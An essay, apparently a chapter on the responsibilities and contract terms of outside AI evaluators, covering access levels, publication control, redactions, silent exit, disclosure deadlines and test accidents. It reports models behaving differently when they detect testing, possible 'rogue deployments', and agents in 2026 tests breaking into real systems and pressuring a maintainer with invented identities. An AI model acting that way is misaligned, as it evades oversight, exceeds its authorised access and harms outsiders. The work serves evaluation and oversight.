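An independent evaluator is less likely to share the developer's purpose, which reduces its blame under Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity. It is also more likely to report honestly. But if it softens a report anyway, it lacks the excuse a dependent evaluator might have, that it acted badly because it would otherwise have had to close down.

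An independent evaluator's opinion should also carry more weight. In the earlier calculation of centrality, the chance of release was 80%, and the endorsement was necessary for 20 of those percentage points, or a quarter. If people trusted the evaluator more, the endorsement might be necessary for 30 points out of 90, or a third. A careless endorsement therefore contributes more to a bad release when it comes from a trusted evaluator than when it comes from one that everybody discounts.

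Independence does not make an evaluator responsible for failing to stop a release it opposed. If it warned the developer clearly, it can still fairly answer that it had no veto. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer even under imperfect conditions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It published that criticism even though Anthropic could have blocked it.

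### Should an evaluator have a veto?

The obvious way to make an evaluator's independence affect release decisions is to let the evaluator stop a release. The evaluator in the hospital case knew that blocking one method of attack was not enough, and it had less to gain than the developer from releasing the model early. With a veto, it could have insisted on a search for similar methods. The developer would also have had a reason to deal with the problem sooner, because it could not have overruled the evaluator just before release.

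Critics can object that a veto would let a few unelected private experts keep a product from millions of people who might benefit from it but would have no say in the decision. This is a fair objection, although the developer's executives are also unelected and already make decisions that put the public at risk. A legislature could answer much of this objection by defining the grounds for a veto, requiring the evaluator to publish its reasons and allowing an appeal.

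Error is harder to deal with. An evaluator that vetoed every model flagged by the weak test described earlier would stop 60 bad releases and 40 good ones, and let 140 bad ones through. This would be worthwhile if stopping a bad release did more than two-thirds as much good as stopping a good one did harm. But if only 20 models in 1,000 were bad, the same test would flag 6 of them and 49 of the 980 good ones, so stopping a bad release would have to do about eight times as much good as stopping a good one did harm. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, but much harder of one that sometimes gives poor legal advice.

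A veto would also create a greater incentive to capture the evaluator. A developer gains little by influencing an organisation that can only advise it, but both the developer and its competitors might go to great lengths to influence one that could delay the developer's main product. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. If evaluators had a veto, this omission would matter a great deal, because a rival could use a safety finding to delay a release.

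A temporary power to block deployment would avoid the worst of these problems. The law might let an evaluator delay a deployment for two weeks, on grounds of severe harm set out in advance, while an accountable public authority examined the evidence and made the final decision. If the delay was a mistake, people would lose two weeks of the model's benefits instead of all of them. The delay would also have to cover use inside the developer's company, or the developer could keep running a dangerous model while it waited.

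Governments should change who chooses and pays evaluators before giving them even the power to delay a release. A developer that could pick its evaluator would pick one unlikely to object, and could then tell customers that an organisation with the power to delay the model had seen no reason to. The evaluator would then bear much more responsibility for the release, because it could no longer say that it had no control over the decision.

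## Agreeing the terms: access, publication and withdrawal

An evaluator without a veto depends mostly on its contract. It usually has to agree terms on access, time and publication before seeing the model, and those terms affect what people can later blame it for. A short test may excuse an evaluator for missing a flaw, but not for writing its report as though it had tested the model for longer.

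### What each level of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it about the model, and how long it has. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers and sometimes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator access to everything, including the activations (the internal numbers from which the model computes its answer), and lets it fine-tune the model.

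They combine these into three access levels. The last column below gives invented examples of findings an evaluator at each level could reasonably write.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | A finding it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "We tried 40 known attacks and two of them worked" |
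| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in ability | "The safeguards fail in these places, which the company's own tests did not cover" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "We trained the model to bring out this ability, and it still could not do the task" |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches what the Code calls "best practice", although they expect the standard to change. On their reading, a developer could truthfully claim best practice while letting outsiders do little more than query the model.

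An evaluator needs much less access to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If it gets working attack instructions out of a model with ordinary prompts, it has shown at AL1 that the model is dangerous. If it fails to get them, someone with more access or patience might still succeed.

Time matters for the same reason. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note, whereas the longest assessments they describe last more than 20 working days. If testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness on any given day, they will find it within five days about 23% of the time and within 20 days about 64% of the time. The real difference is probably larger, because testers spend the first days learning how the model behaves and building tests for it.

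Some dangers are hard to find at AL1 however long the test lasts. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, it acted covertly in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. In another trial, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning might have reported 13.2% as the model's normal rate.

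Reading the chain of thought is not always enough. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of test recognition in 6.5% of cases, but the model's written output mentioned this in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this rule, but its evidence is a good reason not to describe a model as honest based on a black-box test.

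Developers have reasonable grounds for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out a model's size and design, and one that knows how the safeguards work could leak that knowledge to attackers. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and strict limits on who sees what. A developer worried about leaks should usually try these before refusing access.

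### OpenAI's control over publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. The published terms let an evaluator use its results for research and publication if the use is not commercial, it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand.

The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the evaluator's proposed publication date, and this test applies separately to each version and snapshot. An evaluator that finds something alarming before a release therefore needs permission to tell anyone outside the company.

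Evaluators may still be unable to publish their findings after the release. They often test an early snapshot, or a version with fewer safeguards, that the public never gets. Findings from those versions stay confidential even if the public model behaves in almost the same way. An evaluator that tested the exact version OpenAI released would still need written approval for the text. Another clause makes all the evaluator's work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract confidential, so an evaluator could not easily tell the public why it was saying so little. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the terms, since this lets evaluators discuss them.

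Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. It exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. It also allows disclosures required by a law or court, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the published excerpts allows an evaluator to voluntarily warn a regulator or a customer.

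Suppose the evaluator in the hospital case had signed the stricter terms. It found the weakness in a snapshot that the developer changed before release. Because the public never received that snapshot, the finding would remain confidential after the release. The evaluator would need the developer's approval to tell the hospital that blocking one method was not enough. It could buy ordinary access to the public model and look for the weakness again, but a lawyer might argue that it knew where to look only because of its confidential work.

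OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. It says that it tries to enable publication, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review. In an online discussion of one of these, METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Sato said that details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report had been cut. He said that none of this affected the conclusions.

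These examples suggest that OpenAI has used its power fairly mildly, but they are limited evidence because nobody outside the company can count the reports it refused or the ones evaluators decided not to propose. Accuracy is too weak a reason for a right of approval, which also lets the developer refuse accurate reports. Evaluators do make mistakes, and often only the developer can spot them, but it could do so just as well with a right to comment.

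The excerpts contain detailed terms on what evaluators may publish about OpenAI but no matching limit on how OpenAI may describe the evaluators' work. An evaluator should ask for one. Otherwise the developer could write "external experts found no critical issues" in its system card, and the evaluator might need the developer's permission to add that the testing lasted only three days.

An evaluator may also limit what its own staff can say. METR lets its staff make specific points about developers based on public information, but tells them to avoid blanket statements outside official communication, such as that no company's model can come close to doing a particular task. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but an evaluator with such a policy cannot blame all of its silence on the developer's contract.

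### METR's pilot with four companies

METR obtained much better terms for the pilot it ran in February and March 2026 and published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote a single public report on all four.

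The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, under which METR had needed approval. The companies may not have welcomed the report's conclusion that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), though the agents could not have made these very hard to stop. The access also helped. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) told its supporters that it had been able to set a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

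The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some supporting details without a note. A company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, but readers cannot tell from it whether a fifth company started and then left.

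METR sometimes left out unflattering claims although no clause required it to, so a contract that let it publish everything might not have prevented the omissions. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of a voluntary pilot, although a company that has publicly promised outside testing would find METR hard to replace. METR did at least tell readers about the omissions, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

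### What Anthropic withheld in November 2026

By the autumn METR also had a team with employee-like access at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, states that the team had six members and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. Even without a veto, a company can still have a great deal of control over the evidence in a report.

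METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

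Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can still see an estimate of the speed-up based on benchmark scores, which is 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Details of the bottlenecks would have helped readers judge whether the speed-up was likely to continue.

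METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It put a statement about the redactions at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

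Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, since a report about dangerously fast progress should not help competitors go faster. But information that would help a competitor may also be commercially valuable or embarrassing, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors were therefore among the people who might rely on the redacted report.

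The public and private versions of a document can leave different impressions without either being false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public August risk report with the version METR read. The company wrote publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Only someone who had read the private version could have made this comparison, and METR was free to publish it.

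According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check midway through the assessment, which would have looked at how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, and it told readers about the cancellation. If it had been unable to, outsiders would not have known that the check had been planned.

METR published a companion piece on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

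People disagree about whether such a bargain is acceptable. Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version. This would partly address Cotra's concern. If a public authority or a second evaluator could read the unredacted report, the public would no longer depend on METR's judgement alone, and competitors would learn nothing.

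### The arithmetic of silent exit

A company that withdraws without public notice hides the whole assessment, while redactions hide only part of it. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 assessments and reach an adverse conclusion in 20 of them. If 10 of those 20 companies withdraw before publication and nobody tells the public, readers see 90 reports, of which 10 are adverse. They will think that about 11% of assessments reach an adverse conclusion, when the true figure is 20%.

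In general, if *a* is the share of assessments that are adverse and *q* is the share of those companies that leave, then

adverse share that readers see = *a*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *aq*)

If every company with an adverse result left, readers would see 80 favourable reports and no others.

Silent exit leaves each of the 80 favourable reports as accurate as before, but it misleads people about the industry as a whole and about the companies with no report. If another 100 companies never invited an evaluator, 110 would have no report, and a customer could not tell which 10 of them had left after receiving bad news.

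Announcing the exits would solve most of this problem. Suppose that five companies with favourable results also leave, perhaps because of a merger or a budget cut. Readers see 85 reports, 10 of them adverse, and a list of the 15 companies that left, so they can work out that between 10% and 25% of the assessments were adverse. That range includes the true figure. An exit would also be evidence of an adverse result, because 10 of the 15 companies that left had one. This is unfair to the other five, but they could remove the suspicion by letting the evaluator publish.

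The option to leave silently can do harm even when no company uses it. A company that dislikes a draft can point out that it is free to leave, and the evaluator may soften the report to avoid losing months of work. Suppose five of the 10 companies that would have left stay because the evaluator softens their reports. Readers will then see 85 favourable reports, five of which are misleading. This is worse than losing the five reports, because customers will trust those models on the evaluator's word. The evaluator will also be directly responsible for misleading them.

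The best defence of silent exit is that more companies will take part if it is allowed. In the example, all 20 companies with adverse results learned about their problems, and the public saw 10 adverse reports. Suppose that requiring exits to be announced would stop participants from leaving but put some companies off joining. If fewer than 50 joined, and the same share had problems, the public would see fewer than 10 adverse reports and fewer companies would learn about their problems. So METR may have been right to offer silent exit in a pilot that had no established template. The defence weakens once customers expect outside testing or laws require it, because companies then have other reasons to take part.

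Evaluators can also withdraw, and they need to be free to say so publicly. If an evaluator resigns because the developer withheld a promised model, but the contract forbids any announcement, the developer can go on citing the evaluator's earlier work. Hinting is no substitute for a right to speak, because hints can also reveal confidential information. METR warns its staff that even confirming that they lack access to something can do this, since people can work out the rest by elimination.

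### Minimum terms

An evaluator should try to get the following terms in writing before it starts:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The contract identifies the version to be tested, and the developer explains how the released version differs | Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether its findings apply to the model that people use |
| The evaluator gets the access that its question requires, and may state what it did not get | Readers need to know which dangers the test could not have revealed |
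| Testing lasts an agreed number of working days and ends before the developer decides on release | A late result cannot affect the decision, and a short delay in granting access can use up most of a short test |
| Confidentiality covers listed subjects, such as trade secrets and instructions for attacks, and does not cover general findings about risk after a release | A finding from an unreleased snapshot may still matter to users of the public model |
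| The evaluator may tell a named public authority about a severe and urgent danger | It may otherwise have to choose between breaking its contract and letting people come to harm |
| The developer has a fixed period to correct facts and request redactions, but cannot approve the conclusions | Without a deadline, a developer could block a report by never replying |
| The evaluator may say what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it | Readers can then decide how much to rely on the evaluator's judgement |
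| A public authority or second evaluator may read the unredacted report | Someone other than the developer can check whether the redactions were justified |
| The evaluator approves any description of its work by the developer, and may correct misleading ones in public | The developer might otherwise present a narrow test as general approval |
| Either side may leave, but both may announce that the assessment began, when it ended and who ended it. The evaluator is paid for the work it has done | The public can see the exit, and the evaluator has less reason to soften its report to prevent one |

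Evaluators also have good reason to request the right to compare the private and public versions of a document. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator that sees only the redacted draft cannot judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

Few developers are likely to accept all of these terms, and an evaluator without much leverage will have to give some up. It should usually give up access before it gives up the right to describe the limits of its work. An evaluator with black-box access and five days can write a short, honest report and explain in it how little it could examine. If it has excellent access but cannot mention a redaction, a cancelled test or a withdrawal, its report may mislead the people who rely on it even if every sentence is true.

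## Testing within limits the client sets: security consultants

Security consultants have worked under contracts like these for decades. In a penetration test, a company pays consultants to attack its computer systems as a criminal would, and then decides for itself what to do about the weaknesses they find. Most engagements go roughly like this:

1. The client gives written permission. Without it, the consultants would be breaking the law, which in the United States chiefly means the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
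2. The two sides agree on the scope, which lists the systems that the consultants may attack and those they must leave alone.
3. They agree on rules of engagement, such as which methods are off limits, whom to call if something breaks and when to stop.
4. The consultants attack, then write a report that ranks the weaknesses by severity, explains how an attacker could use them and recommends repairs.
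5. The client repairs each weakness or formally accepts the risk of leaving it. Acceptance usually means that a named executive signs a record giving the reason and a date for reviewing the decision.
6. The consultants test the repairs.

In the hospital case, nobody took the sixth step of testing the developer's repair against similar attacks. Penetration testers often do several rounds of testing and repair with a client, as Brundage and colleagues note. An evaluator could write a second round into its contract, with a few days to test variations on whatever it found in the first.

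Brundage and colleagues also observe that consultants can think like a company's enemies while staying on good terms with it. This is easier for consultants than for AI evaluators, because a client that orders a penetration test usually wants to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. A developer that mainly wants a reassuring line for its system card may be less willing to hear about them.

### When the client accepts the risk

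Once a client has accepted a risk, consultants generally consider it the client's responsibility, and they have good reasons. The client knows what a repair would cost and what else it could do with the money, while the consultants may have spent two weeks looking at one part of the business. If a shop keeps an old payment system until January because replacing it would mean closing in December, the consultants can hardly say the decision is wrong. If they had to answer for every risk a client accepted, they would also start avoiding clients with poor security, who need them most.

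Another reason is that the client will suffer if it decides badly, but often it bears only part of the harm. Suppose that a weakness would cost $2 million to repair and that an attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting it. An attack would cost the client $10 million and its customers $90 million. The client's expected loss is $500,000, so it saves money by accepting the risk. But the combined expected loss is $5 million, more than twice the cost of the repair. The client would have to bear at least 40% of the damage for the repair to pay for itself.

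Software makers face the same choice whenever they decide which flaws to repair first. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, points out that they are deciding what risks to expose their users to. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, and thinks it is often reasonable to accept the risk of minor flaws. Accepting the risk of serious flaws is harder to defend, because users rarely know that anyone has made the decision.

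In the hospital case, the developer accepted the risk of similar attacks, the hospital did not know about it, and the patients had probably never heard of the model. A client can give up its own right to complain about a risk, but not its customers' rights. The developer's signature is therefore a good defense if the developer later blames the evaluator, but not if a patient asks why nobody said anything.

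This doesn't make the evaluator to blame for the developer's decision. If anything, the developer is more to blame than a client that risks only its own money. But the evaluator is responsible for describing accurately the risk the developer is accepting. If a weakness could kill patients, a report that rates it "medium" because the developer would lose little money misinforms the executive who signs. Evaluators should rate severity by the harm to everyone and say who would suffer it. They might also ask for the signature of someone senior enough to delay the release, since a product manager with a launch date to meet is likely to accept most risks.

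### The suits against Trustwave

In late 2013 hackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. The following March, two banks sued Target and the security firm Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had assessed Target's security, missed serious weaknesses and failed to notice the intrusion. Trustwave replied that Target had never handed over responsibility for its security and that Trustwave did not monitor its network. The banks soon dropped the suit, so no court decided whether a security assessor owed them anything.

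The casino company Affinity Gaming got further with its complaint against Trustwave, which it had hired in October 2013 to investigate a theft of its customers' card details. Trustwave's staff worked on the case for more than two months and, according to SecurityWeek's account of the complaint, told Affinity that they had removed the malicious software and contained the breach. A few months later, Affinity asked Ernst & Young for a penetration test, and the testers found activity linked to software that Trustwave was supposed to have removed.

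Trustwave denied the allegations. *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (Trader, 2016) reports that in September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's claims for breach of contract and fraud go ahead but dismissed its claims for gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation. The judge also allowed a claim based on a "special relationship", because Affinity alleged that Trustwave had said it had specialised knowledge that put it in a position of superiority. The ruling was about whether Affinity's complaint was adequate, so it does not establish that Trustwave did anything wrong.

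Lawyers told Law360 that such suits could be hard to win if the contract strongly limits liability or the client didn't tell the investigators everything. Security firms' contracts commonly cap the damages a client can claim, so even a client with a good case may recover little. The contracts also commonly disclaim any guarantee that the firm has found every weakness and state that only the client may rely on the report.

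Affinity could point to a contract and to promises Trustwave had made to it, but the banks in the Target case had neither. An evaluator that does poor work may likewise face more legal risk from the developer than from the hospital, although the hospital is less able to protect itself. It makes sense for the law to limit outsiders' claims, because few small firms could afford to test anything if everyone a hacker might hurt could sue them. But a limit on what an evaluator has to pay does not show how much it is to blame.

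### Telling the maker first and the public later

Many people who find security flaws have no client. They buy or download a product, find a flaw and have to decide whom to tell. If they tell only the maker, the maker may do nothing, but if they publish at once, criminals can use the flaw before anyone repairs it. Security researchers have largely settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a deadline.

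CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, has long been a model for disclosing them. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero set new deadlines in November 2026. AI developers now report flaws too, because their models are good at finding them in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days.

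| Finder | Deadline after the report | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if the threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw; later if the repair means changing a standard |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | A separate policy for flaws that attackers are already using; rare extensions for hardware |
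| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws; 45 for others | Seven days if attackers are already using the flaw; a negotiated date if nobody can repair it quickly |

A disclosure deadline gives whoever finds a flaw some power without a veto. Project Zero cannot make a company fix a flaw, but the company can no longer keep it secret by ignoring the report. Google Project Zero (2019) credits its policy with making one company respond 40% faster over seven years, and has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. It also applies the policy to Google, its own employer. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list, showed six flaws past their deadline in early November 2026, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. A team that had to decide each case separately would probably find it harder to embarrass its own company.

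The deadlines are getting shorter mainly because of AI. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich, and attackers can search just as fast. Anthropic reports that different people increasingly find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users for less time than it used to.

Short deadlines have drawbacks. Software makers told Project Zero that they might have to fix the flaws it reported before worse ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. An AI developer might similarly neglect a serious fault that its own staff had found to deal with a lesser one before an evaluator published it.

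External AI evaluators have contracts and confidentiality duties, as penetration testers do, but they find faults in products the public will use, as Project Zero does. They could combine the two practices by writing a disclosure deadline into the contract. In the hospital case, the attack came months after the release, so a 45-day deadline would have given the hospital time to restrict what the model could do. The clause could lapse if the developer decided not to deploy the model, since the fault would then endanger nobody.

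### Faults that are slow to repair or dangerous to describe

A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a model's weakness may come from its training, and blocking one prompt may leave hundreds of similar ones that work. If the public can download the model, the developer cannot recall the copies. A deadline could easily expire before the developer has a repair.

Security researchers have dealt with hardware flaws that are difficult to fix. Google allowed 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Evaluators could also allow extra time for difficult faults, but a developer would then have a reason to describe every fault as difficult. Evaluators could grant the extension only if the developer protects users in the meantime, perhaps by turning off the affected feature or limiting it to customers it has checked.

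It is also hard to tell when a fault in a model has been fixed. Even with ordinary software flaws, Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a company before they agreed that a flaw was fixed. Project Zero still tracks fixes, but it now publishes on the same date whether or not the flaw has been fixed. AI evaluators would benefit from this rule, because they could otherwise argue with a developer for months about whether a safeguard that stops 95% of attacks counts as a fix.

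Publishing full details may help attackers more than users. Willis (2025) announced a partial solution for software. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google's Project Zero publicly names the maker and the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but withholds technical details. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it had reported a serious weakness in a model's cyber safeguards on March 3 and would publish more on April 17. A hospital could then keep the model away from important systems until it learned more.

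Attackers can learn where to look even from a notice without details. Willis expects such a notice to give them no material help, and adds that people already assume complicated software has flaws. This argument is less convincing for AI models, because finding an unknown flaw in a phone's software takes skill, while someone who hears that a patient user can get past a model's safeguards through conversation may only need to keep trying.

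Evaluators should never publish the details of some faults. A software flaw is mostly harmless once everyone has installed the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous whatever the developer does to its model. The evaluator could still publish that the fault existed, how serious it was and whether the developer had dealt with it, and give the details to a public authority.

Several companies' models may share a fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to every organisation that had signed up to hear about that model or type of harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI faults. Eight coordinated with other organisations, only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The paper also presents a form, built with advice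 from 49 experts, that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. This would save an independent researcher a lot of work, but an evaluator under contract might still need the developer's permission to warn its competitors.

### Safe harbours for people who report faults

People who test a model without an invitation may lose their accounts or be sued. A safe harbour protects them if they follow certain rules. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In January 2026, HackerOne, which helps organisations receive reports of flaws, introduced a private safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, relax some of their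 terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them.

Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for evaluators and auditors. They fear that small firms will avoid testing the riskiest models if one lawsuit over an honest but unwelcome result could ruin them. To qualify, evaluators and auditors would have to test under disclosed rules, report faults responsibly and not misuse sensitive information.

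They also warn against creating a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the audit was supposed to cover. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by protecting evaluators that honestly report a fault, but not those that call a model safe without adequate grounds.

HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Similarly, a developer can let an evaluator attack its model but cannot authorise attacks on a stranger's website. In 2026 several tests went beyond what anyone had authorised.

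### When the test itself does harm

An evaluator is directly responsible if its test hurts someone, because it chose to run the test, set the conditions and could have stopped it. Its lack of a veto over the release does not excuse that harm. When a deployment hurts someone, the evaluator's responsibility is less direct, because the developer's decision to release comes between the evaluator's work and the injury.

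In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

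That month the security company Irregular had a different kind of accident. It meant to cut its tests off from the internet but misconfigured them. In one test, OpenAI (2026) explains, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Developers had trouble too. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations.

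Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failing in these tests was that nobody was monitoring them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment reasonable practice, but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. AISI did have general security monitoring, which raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

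AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved, never told the agents how they could use that access, and set up some tasks incorrectly. It could have discovered these problems beforehand with modest effort, so it bears some blame for putting strangers at risk. It would have been much more to blame if it had ignored a warning or hidden what happened, but it told the people affected, published a detailed account and planned an independent review by METR.

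An evaluator who blames the model because nobody told it to deceive anyone is making a weak excuse. Evaluators test models because they don't know how the models will behave. AISI (2026) seems to agree, writing in a later analysis of the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Repeated testing makes this more important. If each run has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, independently of the others, 122 runs have about a 71% chance of causing at least one. AISI's runs were not independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. An evaluator should therefore judge the risk of the whole series before it starts, not just the risk of a single run.

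The developers share some responsibility because they let evaluators use models with reduced safeguards. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Legal liability is less clear. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent gained unauthorised access on its own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the victim has no contract with the evaluator or the developer, and that the evidence is spread among parties who have different interests in how it is interpreted. The evaluator and developer should therefore agree before a test on who will keep the records, warn anyone affected and pay for repairs.

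Evaluators and developers should also agree on how quickly to tell each other about accidents. AISI discovered the activity on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. It needed some of that time to work out what had happened, but an evaluator that expects developers to meet disclosure deadlines should set itself a much shorter one for reporting its own accidents.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October 1 AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and was able to resume most of its evaluations. Such controls may make a test less realistic, and an agent with fewer tools may appear less dangerous than it is. An evaluator that cannot make a realistic test safe should still run a restricted version and explain in its report what the restrictions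 may have hidden.

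## Giving an opinion that others rely on: financial auditors

Financial auditors have long given opinions based on incomplete evidence. Like AI evaluators, they examine a company that is free to ignore them, and strangers act on their opinions. They word these opinions in standard ways, and courts have spent almost a century deciding who can sue when one is wrong.

### What an auditor signs

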